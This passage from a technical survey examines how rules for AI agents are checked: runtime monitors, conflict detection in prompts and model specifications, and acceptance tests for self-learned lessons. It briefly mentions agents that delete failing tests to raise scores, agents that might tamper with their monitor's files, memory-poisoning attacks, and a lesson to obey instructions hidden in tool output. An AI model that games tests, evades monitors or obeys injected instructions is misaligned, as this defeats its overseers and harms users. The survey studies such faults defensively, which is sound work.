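Checking the rules' conditions caused little delay. It took about three milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks took about 25 seconds, and about one millisecond for the household agent, whose tasks took about 10 seconds. When a rule requires asking a person, the agent must also wait for the answer. The monitor also lowered the household agent's success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

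These tests did not measure whether an agent could disable AgentSpec. An agent that can run arbitrary code might be able to change the monitor's files if it has access to them, so a runtime monitor also needs the protections described earlier.

### Violations that come to light late or never

Checking each action before it happens prevents many violations, but not failures to act. If the shop promises every customer an answer within 14 days, a monitor cannot be certain that the agent has broken the promise until the 14 days are over. Costantini calls the point at which the outcome becomes certain the "crucial state". A promise to answer "eventually" has no such point. An answer could always come the next day, so no monitor can establish that the agent has broken the promise. The shop needs a deadline, and preferably an earlier warning, for example after ten days.

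Harm can also build up from actions that look acceptable one at a time. A monitor that approves every refund under $50 will approve a thousand of them to the same customer unless another constraint limits the total.

A repeated check may never find violations of properties that nobody has specified. In the AgentSpec study, o1 wrote rules from examples and safety guidelines, and the monitor could enforce only those rules. Rules against deleting critical configuration files sometimes listed only the files and folders in the examples, so the monitor missed similar ones. o1 also wrote a rule that was too broad. Given a vague instruction to prevent dangerous spills, it banned all pouring, which would stop a household robot from watering a plant.

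Costantini cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime monitors successfully. The refund agent's rule R6, which repaid anyone who complained about an ordinary purchase, would satisfy all the constraints in this section. The fund could stay above $500 and every customer could get an answer on time even if the agent gave refunds to people who no longer liked the colour of what they had bought.

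## What if the rules are in ordinary language?

The refund agent's rules have had a fixed form so far, with named facts on both sides of an arrow. Many current agents instead follow English sentences. These may be in a system prompt (the standing text a language model receives before any request), in a software project's instruction file, or in a list of lessons that the agent wrote itself. The shop's rules might then look like this:

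- Refund customers whose goods arrive faulty.
- Final-sale items are non-returnable.
- Look after customers who have had a bad experience with us.

No program can calculate labels for these sentences as written. A late parcel may or may not count as "faulty", and a shop that calls an item "non-returnable" may still refund a customer who received it broken. "Look after" might mean a refund, a voucher or an apology.

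### Why the definitions do not carry over

A formal antecedent lists every condition of its rule, but an English sentence often leaves some out. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a coding agent with one rule requiring programs to always dispose of a certain class of objects, and another forbidding them to dispose of one kind of object in that class. The rules conflict if read literally, but not if the second is read as an exception to the first. A code review revealed the problem, and the developers narrowed the first rule.

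Vague terms make conflicts harder to identify. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of instructions with deliberate conflicts. Annotators had to revise pairs such as "150–200 words" and "brief", because "brief" has no word limit, so the results cover only clear conflicts.

A vague term can make two rules conflict. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gave two language models twelve rules for writing code. One rule was that a function should preserve the numeric type of its input. Another was that invalid input, including "type violations", must raise an error. The models then had to write a function that calculates n(3n − 2). With only the rule about preserving types, both wrote code that returns 29.75 for n = 3.5. With all twelve rules, both wrote code that rejects 3.5, because they now treated a number with a decimal part as a type violation. Of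 the eleven other rules, only the one about invalid input restored the old result when removed.

An inference engine also applies rules by a fixed procedure, whereas a language model may fail to follow a rule that plainly applies. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on coding tasks with known user preferences. The models satisfied 31.6% of the applicable preferences when given no rules and only 55.0% when given the full list.

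This makes redundancy hard to define, because removing a sentence from a prompt may change the result on only some runs. In another of Mitsui's tests, removing one seemingly unrelated rule restored the intended result in four of nine runs. A sentence that repeats another is logically redundant, but it might make the model more likely to comply.

### Comparing rules in pairs

The simplest approach is to show a language model two rules and ask whether they clash. *Arbiter* (Mason, March 2026, corrected October 2026) applied this idea to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mason divided the 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks, each labeled with the topics it governs and whether it requires, forbids, advises or informs.

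Applying five tests to every pair would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks, a figure that counts each pair twice and also pairs each block with itself. Arbiter instead compares only blocks whose labels suggest that they could interfere, for instance because they govern the same tool. That leaves 100 to 200 pairs. Mason lists 21 "interference patterns":

| Pattern | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list tool, but never use it when committing code |
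| Overlap | 13 | Three differently worded instructions to read a file before editing it |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Run steps in parallel, but follow a fixed order when committing code |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while another rule forbids editing files from the command line |

Mason judged 20 of the 21 patterns statically detectable, meaning a program could find them by comparing labels, without a language model. However, Mason labelled both the blocks and the patterns by hand, and no second person repeated the work. The 21 patterns are also both the study's result and the standard for judging it, so the study does not measure how many faults Arbiter misses or wrongly reports.

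The figure of 20 also leaves out the hardest step, which is interpreting the text to decide what each block requires or forbids. Once somebody has marked one block as requiring the to-do tool and another as forbidding it, a program can spot the clash. Arbiter uses a language model to look for all overlaps except exact repetitions. Even the four contradictions are open to interpretation. The ban on the to-do tool covers only commits and similar tasks, so a reader could take it as an exception, much like the rules that override a default in ONCOCIN.

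Mason also had ten language models read the prompt in turn and note anything interesting. This and shorter runs on two other coding agents produced 152 findings for 27 cents. Nobody recorded which findings were correct, and the October correction withdrew an earlier claim that a person had reviewed them all.

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, did check what their model reported. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the instruction files of 100 popular software projects, one whole file at a time. It flagged 28 conflicts, of which one of the researchers confirmed 16, or 57%. In one confirmed case, a file told the agent to put new components in two different folders. The review covered only flagged cases, so it does not show how many conflicts the model missed.

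Mitsui's results suggest that a model can miss many of the clashes between rules. Mitsui wrote rules that deliberately opposed existing ones and asked two models to find the clashes. With the same instructions, one model found nine of the eleven clashes and the other found only five.

### Extracting rules and grouping them

A program can also turn the text into structured rules before looking for conflicts. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) use a language model to split a document into rules, each with a condition, an action, a link to the original passage and a few tags. They extracted 195 rules from a basketball labour agreement, which form 18,915 pairs. Their method compares only pairs of rules that share a tag. A language model then classifies each of those pairs as duplicate, overlapping, conflicting or independent.

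*NL2CA* (2025) describes a filter for duplicates that takes less computation, comparing each new rule with only the five existing rules whose names are most similar. This would suit an agent that adds one lesson at a time but would be a poor way to find conflicts. Mitsui's two rules have no words in common, so the filter might never compare them. Tags can fail in the same way if one rule has the tag "numbers" and the other has "errors".

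Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, apply a more elaborate method to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Their tool, VeriSpec, extracts 405 rules. Each has a precondition P, a required behaviour Q and a level of authority. Two rules at the same level are inconsistent if there is a situation s such that

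P₁(s) and P₂(s) both hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s),

even after taking into account the examples and exceptions in the surrounding text. This resembles the earlier definition of conflict, with a situation in place of the input set. People don't have to declare impermissible sets, because a language model judges whether any response could satisfy both rules. The drawback is that the result is now only as reliable as the model's judgement.

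The 405 rules make 81,810 pairs. To avoid comparing them all, VeriSpec builds a graph that links rules that share a topic, a subsection, a worked example or a cross-reference. It uses 45 topics, and a rule can belong to several. VeriSpec then merges small groups with related ones, which leaves 32 units of 5 to 26 rules. The language model, Claude Opus 5, reads one unit at a time. Because a unit can include rules from distant parts of the document, the model can find clashes between them.

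For example, a rule that the model should change only what the user asked for can conflict with a rule that code should run. Suppose a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model to add comments and reply with only the code. The model must either leave the error in or make a change the user didn't request.

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. All used Claude Opus 5 and made five attempts. In the table, "justification" means the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response satisfies both rules, and show that the surrounding text does not resolve the clash.

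| What the model received | Justification | Reported | Confirmed | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| Whole document, in one request | No | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Text of one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by the graph | No | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
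| Extracted rules, grouped by the graph (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

The justification reduced false alarms the most, cutting the reports from 221 to 13. Most of the invalid reports didn't account for something in the document that resolved the clash, such as an explicit exception.

Two reviewers examined each report independently and discussed any disagreement. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five confirmed cases and began internal discussions, though this does not mean they accepted every case as a fault. At least one case is doubtful. The supposed conflict is between a rule that the model may be polite to avoid worsening someone's worries about their self-image and a rule that it should not flatter users. A model that declines to flatter breaks neither rule, because the first permits politeness but does not require it. Without this case, the precision would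 be four in 13, or 31%.

### Translating the rules into logic

Translating the sentences into a formal language lets us use the older checks again. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this for 64 safety requirements of a kidney dialysis machine. A language model turned them into formulas for an SMT solver, using a fixed list of 85 variables. The fixed list prevents problems like the one with "reimburse", where a new name hides a clash. The solver found the requirements consistent and reported two of them as redundant.

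The consistency test checks only whether all the requirements can hold at once, so it passes rules that are only temporarily consistent in Zhang and Luqi's sense. If the shop's first two sentences were translated as `damaged → refund` and `final_sale → ¬refund`, the solver would find their conflict only if it assumed that `damaged` and `final_sale` were both true.

One of the two redundant requirements applies when the pressure in the machine's venous line falls below a limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so logically the first can never apply. But in a real machine the pressure may still fall below the limit, and the first requirement is there for that case. A program that deleted it as redundant could remove a safeguard. Hall and Eiers treat such a result as a reason for an engineer to look at the requirements.

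The translation may also be wrong. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each requirement five times and used the solver to check whether the versions were equivalent. They were not equivalent for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, if a requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, one version may include the end points and another may exclude them. The solver supplies a value on which the versions differ, such as 33 °C, and the model rewords the requirement until all the translations agree. This worked for all 12, and a person can then review the new wording.

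Five matching translations can still share a misreading. Mitsui cites experiments by Richter and Papadakis in which models kept choosing the same interpretation of an incomplete requirement. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a translator turns each formal rule back into English without seeing the original sentence. The system then compares the result with the original and looks for any sentences or rules that have no counterpart.

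Xie and colleagues chose not to translate the Model Spec because formal languages tend to blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must". This objection is weaker for the requirements of dialysis machines, which contain numbers and definite conditions, but an instruction such as "Look after customers who have had a bad experience" has no obvious formal translation.

Checking the translation also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do if the agent keeps following the English sentences. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a solver draws the conclusions from the translated policy, so the rules in force are the ones a program can check. But a language model still supplies the facts of each case. For the refund agent, it would have to decide whether a late parcel counts as faulty, and no check of the rules covers that decision.

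### What an agent does with an undetected conflict

An agent with conflicting instructions usually follows one of them without mentioning the conflict. When He and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions with one or two conflicts, it answered without pointing them out in 97.5% of cases. The best model in their comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases.

In tests by He and colleagues, the models were much better at recognising conflicts when asked directly. The F1 score combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. GPT-4o's F1 score was 84.9%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1's was 91.5%, compared with about 49% for random guessing. So a separate check can reveal a conflict that the same model would pass over while working.

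Newer models are no more likely to point out conflicts between their instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) tested 14 models with downloadable weights and analyzed nearly 1.9 million replies. The models were given instructions that conflicted on matters such as which tool to call first or how to write the names in a file, and a program determined which instruction each reply followed. At most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. The study used keywords to find these replies, so it may have missed a few.

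The order of the instructions had a large effect. When both were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When they were in separate messages, the range was only 23% to 63%. A study by He and colleagues found instead that models were more likely to follow the later instruction in a single message. It used different models and writing tasks such as emails and stories, which may explain the disagreement. An agent that moves a lesson within its list may therefore change the lesson's priority, and nobody can predict the direction of the change without testing the agent's model.

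Explicit priorities help, but they are less reliable than in a rule engine. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the models to follow the lower-numbered one when two conflicted. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B did so in 98.5% of the replies that followed either instruction. The figure falls to 87% if replies that followed neither count as failures. By that stricter measure, no model reached 95%, even with only two priority levels.

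Putting the shop's policy in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it either. When an operator's instruction came first in the system message and conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen 3 models followed it only 6% to 17% of the time, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it 63% and 76% of the time. VeriSpec ignores clashes between levels of authority because the Model Spec already ranks them, but a model may not follow that ranking.

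### Can a language model's verdict be repeated?

Prompting a model to look for conflicts makes it find more, but also causes false alarms. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o with such a prompt asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions that had conflicts and 40% of those that didn't. Half of the instructions had conflicts. If only one in 20 did, 1,000 instructions would produce 48 correct warnings and 380 false ones at the same rates.

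A language model may also refuse to do the check, and a refusal, like a check that runs out of time, does not count as a pass. Xie and colleagues had to replace the names of OpenAI and its models in the Model Spec because commercial models often declined to analyse the original. Even then, Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of their requests under its restrictions on cybersecurity content.

Even when the model answers, it may give a different answer next time. Most of the evidence comes from models that judge other models' work:

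| Study | What the researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) | 50 comparisons of two answers, ten times each, with the judge's randomness set to zero | 80% had the same verdict every time |
| *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) | Comparisons of two models' answers, with nothing changed | 21.2% of the outcomes changed |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) | 774 verdicts on whether an agent had admitted leaving work incomplete, eight times each | 91.1% had the same verdict every time |

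The last result may be better because the judge was asked a more definite question than which of two answers is preferable. None of these studies is about conflicts between rules. The closest evidence on those comes from VeriSpec, whose five passes produced 17 reports of 13 different candidates, so at least nine candidates turned up only once. With so few repeats, a sixth pass would probably have found more, although Xie and colleagues say that the number of candidates levelled off by the fifth.

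A majority vote can make the verdicts more stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge needed 11 votes on average to match its own 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. For VeriSpec, however, a majority vote would have kept at most two of the five confirmed inconsistencies, because with 17 reports for 13 candidates, no more than two candidates can have appeared in three or more of the five passes. Collecting every report finds more conflicts but gives people more false alarms to review.

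Asking a model repeatedly does not help when it makes the same mistake every time. Mitsui asked two models five times each which existing rules conflicted with the one about preserving numeric types. Neither ever named the rule about invalid input, so a vote would have unanimously found no conflict between the two rules. Running the generated code on a stored case exposed the problem, because the input 3.5 produced an error where the recorded answer was 29.75.

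## How do current agents screen their own rule changes?

Most of the 2026 systems that screen an agent's changes rely on running the agent, much as Mitsui ran code on a stored case. Before a rule update takes effect, it must pass an acceptance test, in which the system tries out the change and compares the results with some standard.

### What happens without a test

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each task and keep it in memory. They tested each lesson on tasks it should help with, on tasks that merely looked similar, and on tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped on the first group of tasks but did harm on the second, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, even when it kept only those that had improved its result on the original task.

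*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reports that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. The agent can learn a lesson that is right in one situation and apply it too widely. For example, a shop manager might waive the receipt requirement for a regular customer whose purchase is on record, and the agent might conclude that nobody needs a receipt.

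Outsiders can also plant false lessons. *DOPPELVET* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites one attack that corrupts an agent's long-term memory or reference material, and another that inserts malicious records through ordinary interactions with it. A planted lesson can stay inactive for several sessions, so the harm may appear long after the conversation that caused it.

Removing a bad lesson later may not be enough, because the agent may have based other lessons on it. Chen and colleagues found much more research on keeping bad entries out and containing their effects than on repairing whatever the agent derived from them.

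### Scoring guardrails on labelled sessions

AutoSpec starts from guardrails that experts wrote in AgentSpec, the monitoring language described earlier. It revises them to fit sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe, in a loop of five steps:

1. Run the current rules on every labelled session. A session counts as unsafe if any rule fires at any step.
2. Collect the mistakes. A false alarm means that a rule is too broad, and a missed unsafe session means that the rules are too narrow.
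3. Pass the mistakes to a program for inductive logic programming, which looks for the simplest combination of conditions that separates the missed sessions from the false alarms.
4. Use those conditions to build candidate edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add a new rule, and a candidate may combine several edits.
5. Score every candidate on the labelled sessions. Adopt the best one if it beats the current rules, and otherwise stop.

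The loop also ends when the rules reach a target score or after a set number of rounds. In an example from Ma and colleagues, AutoSpec starts with one rule, which flags every network call. The rule wrongly flags nine harmless scripts that use a package manager (a program for installing software), so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. In the next round, it finds a script that sends stored credentials to an outside machine by a route the rule does not cover, so it adds a rule for anything that reads credentials and contacts an outside machine.

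The new rule in this example would catch the script only if its conditions also took earlier steps into account. The script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another, but AutoSpec tests each rule on one step at a time. Ma and colleagues allow conditions that consider earlier steps but do not show any here.

AutoSpec scores candidates mainly by F1, or 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of flagged sessions that are unsafe and R (recall) is the share of unsafe sessions that the rules flag. It breaks ties by higher precision, then fewer remaining mistakes, then fewer rules. Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 sessions, 191 from an agent that runs code and 100 from a simulated household robot.

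| Agent | Rules | False alarms | Missed unsafe sessions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Experts' | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| Code | AutoSpec's | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Household | Experts' | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Household | AutoSpec's | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

Ma and colleagues present these as results on sessions held back from the revision, but the household counts cover all 52 unsafe sessions in the data, and both of AutoSpec's F1 scores are identical to its scores on the sessions used to revise the rules. In a separate, more informative experiment, they revised the rules on 70% of the sessions and tested them on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for the code agent and 0.842 for the household robot, though the household figure is based on only about 30 sessions.

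AutoSpec does not test for subsumption or conflict. Ma and colleagues call the last step of the loop verification, but it only scores candidates on the labelled sessions, which is validation in the sense used here. Two AutoSpec rules cannot contradict each other as "refund" and "no_refund" do, because every rule leads to the same verdict, "unsafe". However, one rule can undo an exception in another. Ma and colleagues give an example that can be written as two rules:

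- destructive ∧ ¬temporary_file → unsafe
- uses_rmtree → unsafe

The first rule lets the agent delete temporary files. The second flags every use of rmtree, a command that deletes whole folders, including folders of temporary files. AutoSpec would detect the conflict only if the labelled sessions included a harmless use of rmtree on temporary files. A conflict check would miss it because the permission to delete temporary files is an exception inside a rule. The check could find it if the permission were a separate rule that concluded "safe".

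Subsumed rules can also accumulate. If AutoSpec drops a condition from one rule so that the rule covers everything a second rule does, the second rule stays, because none of AutoSpec's edits deletes a whole rule. Comparing the rules in pairs would find the second rule with almost no computation. AutoSpec took about 20 seconds on a laptop to revise the code agent's rules, and its conditions come from a fixed list of 16 to 24 per domain, so it cannot add a new name for an existing condition.

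A rule change can raise the F1 score while making the agent less safe. The experts' rules for the code agent caught 37 of 38 unsafe sessions and raised 31 false alarms. A candidate that removed all the false alarms but missed five more unsafe sessions would raise F1 from 0.698 to 0.914, so AutoSpec would rank it above the experts' rules. AutoSpec also judges rules only against the labels, so if users approve risky commands out of habit, it may learn an exception for those commands.

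People can read the rules that AutoSpec produces. Ten practitioners gave them an average of 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification, compared with 2.73 for a language model that classified sessions directly. However, AutoSpec's loop does not require anyone to approve an edit.

### One edit, then new simulations

*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) allows much smaller changes. The agent is a simulated controller that manages stock on a limited budget and follows a finite list of rules. When a diagnostic test detects a failure, the protocol selects a predefined edit, which can add a rule, delete one or change a priority. It then runs the edited controller in simulations with new random numbers, or from copies of the same starting state.

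The experiments had three outcomes:

- No single edit could repair failures caused by a lack of resources.
- Some edits partly repaired a failure, but the protocol rejected them because the new controller violated a threshold or a guardrail.
- One edit succeeded. Garrone had removed a rule that smoothed out orders, which made them fluctuate too much, and a single edit corrected this.

The successful repair is weak evidence because it corrected a fault that Garrone had introduced deliberately. The rejected repairs are more interesting because the test blocked changes that fixed part of one problem but broke an important limit.

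Allowing only one edit makes it clear which change caused a new result, but it rules out repairs that need several changes at once. When Ma and colleagues restricted AutoSpec to single edits, its F1 for the code agent fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

A simulation also covers only the runs someone carries out. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) combines tests on new problems with PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. A language model writes a list of rules from small training problems, and PRISM checks the list. If a check takes longer than 900 seconds, the researchers count the list as unverified.

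### Narrowing a rule until it fits

*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google Cloud framework that leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output with separate rules. The paper's example is an agent that processes invoices. An expert starts each change by describing, in ordinary language, what is wrong with a result, and a language model turns the description into a rule.

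Each rule has a set of conditions and a correction. A program evaluates the conditions with fixed operators, such as "equals" and "contains", so the same rule always matches the same cases. Before the expert can approve the rule, the program tests it in three ways:

1. It checks that the rule has the right format.
2. It checks that the rule matches the case that prompted it. If not, the language model broadens the conditions.
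3. It runs the conditions on a sample of past cases. If other cases match unintentionally, the language model narrows the conditions, for example to one vendor or a range of amounts.

The program repeats this cycle up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the expert sees a warning but can still approve the rule. Ordinary code runs the cycle, so the language model cannot skip a test.

Later versions of ripple-down rules, a forerunner of this method, tested each new rule on every stored case it could affect, whereas Agent Gym tests new rules on a sample of cases. If a rule would wrongly change 1% of past cases, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

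The third test can also make a good rule too narrow. Suppose an agent has wrongly refused refunds to 20 customers who received the wrong item, and the manager corrects one of these cases. A rule that covers all 20 would be right, but Agent Gym reports the other 19 as "collateral" matches. The language model might then restrict the rule to one supplier, and the agent would keep refusing refunds for other suppliers' items. The expert has to notice this and ask for a broader rule.

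Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues claim that the loop guarantees that a rule is correct before the expert approves it. The three tests do not justify that claim, and the researchers give no figures for how often approved rules gave the right result.

Before saving a rule, Agent Gym checks for some conflicts: duplicate identifiers, equal priorities within the same scope, and scopes that overlap with those of existing rules. During operation, at most one rule can fire in each scope, but two rules in different scopes can still give incompatible results. For instance, one might approve a refund while another sets the amount to zero. The Rule Checker Program for ONCOCIN had a similar limitation because it compared rules only within a group.

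### Trying to prove a lesson wrong

Tang and colleagues guard against harmful lessons by treating each one as a hypothesis and looking for cases that refute it. A language model writes the lesson in four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and which program can check the result. The system adds the lesson to a temporary copy of the agent and compares the copy with the original on three sets of tasks.

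| Test | Tasks | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 8 tasks where the lesson should help | The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by at least 0.03 |
| Falsification | 16 tasks chosen to expose misuse of the lesson | At most 5% fail |
| Regression | 16 tasks that the agent already solves | The average loss is at most 0.01 |

A lesson has to pass all 16 falsification tasks, because even one failure is a rate of 6.25%, which is over the limit. Some of these tasks are near the limits of the lesson's stated conditions, and others resemble the original task but call for different behaviour.

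Falsification tasks can reveal problems that stored cases miss. For example, a task that combines a late delivery with a final sale could expose the conflict between late → refund and R4, provided that the checking program includes the shop's intended outcome for such a case.

When a lesson helps but causes harm that a narrower condition could avoid, the system narrows it once and tests it again. Tang and colleagues give one example of each decision:

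- **Accepted:** For a return flight, select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The lesson failed none of the 16 falsification tasks.
- **Narrowed:** When a request mentions "reschedule", edit the existing calendar event. The lesson failed three tasks because some requests were really about adding or cancelling an event. The system limited it to requests to change the time of exactly one matching event. It then passed all 16, and its gain fell from 10.4% to 7.6%.
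- **Rejected:** Follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The lesson helped with several of the target tasks but failed five falsification tasks, including some with malicious instructions hidden in the output.

In one run the system accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 even though they passed the transfer test, and these had failed an average of 23% of their falsification tasks. A system that tested only whether lessons were useful would have accepted them too. (The accepted lessons had an average failure rate of 1.28%, which is impossible with 16 tasks and a limit of 5%, so either the run used other settings or the figures contain an error.)

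Across the main experiments, 3.6% of accepted lessons were harmful. The share rose to 10.6% without the falsification tasks, 8.1% without the regression tasks, and 9.4% when a language model judged the results instead of the checking programs. The last figure matters for an agent like the one in the shop, because no simple program can decide whether the agent treated a customer fairly.

Passing 16 tasks is not strong evidence that a lesson is safe. A lesson that does harm in one of every ten relevant situations has a 19% chance of passing 16 randomly chosen tasks (0.9¹⁶). Tang and colleagues' tasks are better than random ones at finding harmful lessons, but they can still miss some. Their standard test uses the raw failure rate, though they also derive a stricter test that allows for chance. With randomly chosen tasks, it would take 59 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that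 the failure rate is at most 5%.

A runtime monitor catches some of the faulty lessons that pass screening. It records when a lesson does not have its expected effect, and the agent stops using lessons that fail too often. Without the monitor, the rate of violations after adoption rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

The system tests a new lesson with the existing ones in place but does not compare lessons with one another. A conflict between two lessons can show up if one of the test tasks triggers both. If none does, the system accepts both lessons. When several lessons apply at once, the system weights them by how well their conditions fit the situation. If two of them are opposites, the agent might follow either one.

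### Updates that get the same score

An acceptance test cannot distinguish a safe update from a harmful one if both produce the same measurements. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated world where an agent must reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four of the possible programs earn 50 points in five steps, but two of them displace the sushi. A test that measures only points and steps has to accept all four or reject all four, whatever its pass mark.

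DoppelVet looks for a second update with exactly the same measurements as the proposed one but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting state and asks a language model whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, with the order of the two updates reversed the second time, and averages the answers. It then accepts the update, rejects it or abstains, and abstaining leaves the agent unchanged. It also abstains if it finds no suitable alternative.

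Duan and colleagues put each of 464 programs through ten generations of updates, each building on the last accepted update. They compared several acceptance tests and switched off monitoring and rollback. "Degraded" in the table means that a program fell below its original level of safety.

| Acceptance test | Accepted a harmful update | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
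| Points and steps only | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| A language model judging each update alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four language-model critics | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0.00% |

The drop from 30.39% to 0.43% means two programs degraded instead of 141. DoppelVet achieved this while keeping 89.58% of the safe updates it was offered.

The effect was much smaller for lessons in ordinary language. Duan and colleagues had DoppelVet choose between pairs of lessons for a customer-service agent, then tried the chosen lessons in 176 new conversations. The agent broke a policy in 34 conversations (19.3%), compared with 40 (22.7%) when the existing test chose the lessons. In the 24 cases where the choice affected whether the agent broke a policy, DoppelVet picked the safer lesson 16 times and the existing test 11 times.

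One likely reason is that DoppelVet can list every possible program in the simulated worlds. For lessons, a language model has to generate an alternative by changing one detail, such as what the agent must check before using a tool, and it may not produce the alternative that would reveal the problem.

The comparison also adds less when the judge is a stronger model. Duan and colleagues measured the chance that a judge gives a harmful update a higher risk score than a safe one. In the simulated worlds, the comparison raised the average over nine models from 76% to 94%, but Claude Opus 5 already scored 99.4% without it. With customer-service conversations, the comparison raised Opus 5's score from 89.5% to 93.7%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the safer of two updates may still be unsafe.

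### Proving a property for every input

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, require a proof instead of relying on chosen cases. Their system has a language model write agent programs, which call other models and tools. A person supplies a precondition Φ, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition Ψ, which the output must satisfy. For a program f, the proof has to establish that

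for every input x, if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(x, f(x)) holds.

In the shop, Φ could require the customer to name an existing order, and Ψ could allow a refund only if the item was damaged, late or wrong. A program that included R6 would fail, because it would refund a customer who merely disliked the colour.

SEVerA makes a proof possible for a program that calls a language model, even though nobody can predict the model's output. It gives each call a contract that the output must satisfy. If an output breaks the contract, SEVerA discards it and calls the model again. If it gets no acceptable output, it uses a fallback that the verifier has already approved. For a refund decision, the fallback could be to pass the case to an employee.

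In SEVerA, a language model proposes the guarded calls and then writes a program that uses them. A verifier tries to prove the postcondition, and if it fails, the language model gets the error and tries again. Once the proof succeeds, training adjusts the models inside the program to improve its performance. Training cannot invalidate the proof, because the proof holds whatever those models produce. If the language model changes the program itself, the new version needs its own proof.

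Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task and found no violations of the constraints. It also outperformed rival methods. It produced successful annotations for 97.0% of programs in a verification benchmark, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. It answered 66.0% of mathematical word problems correctly in another benchmark, compared with 44.7% for the best method that constrains a model's output directly. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to the constraints, which remove bad programs from the search.

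Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents without such constraints broke policies on matters such as refunds and bookings in 68–76% of interactions. They also cite coding agents that raised their scores by deleting failing tests instead of fixing the faults.

An agent can be proved to satisfy its constraints and still fail at its tasks. SEVerA broke no constraint on the airline customer-service tasks but completed only 52.6% of them. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the shop's postcondition. The proof also covers only what people have put into the postcondition and its checkers. If the postcondition did not restrict refunds for complaints, a program with R6 could pass.

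### Which classic checks do these systems omit?

| System | What changes | Standard for acceptance | Main result | Classic checks omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | Guardrail rules | People's labels on past sessions | F1 of 0.957 and 0.842 on new sessions | Redundancy, subsumption, conflict, unfireable rules |
| Garrone's protocol | One rule or priority at a time | Thresholds and guardrails in new simulations | One successful repair; partial repairs rejected | Garrone's outline includes none of the classic checks |
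| Agent Gym | Rules that correct output | A sample of past cases and an expert's approval | No figures | Redundancy, subsumption, conflict across scopes |
| Tang and colleagues' system | Lessons | Programs that check results on 40 tasks | 3.6% of accepted lessons harmful | Redundancy, subsumption, conflict |
| DoppelVet | Programs and lessons | A language model's comparison with an alternative | Degraded programs fell from 30.39% to 0.43% | Redundancy, subsumption, conflict |
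| SEVerA | Programs | A proof of the postcondition for every valid input | No violations | Redundancy, subsumption |

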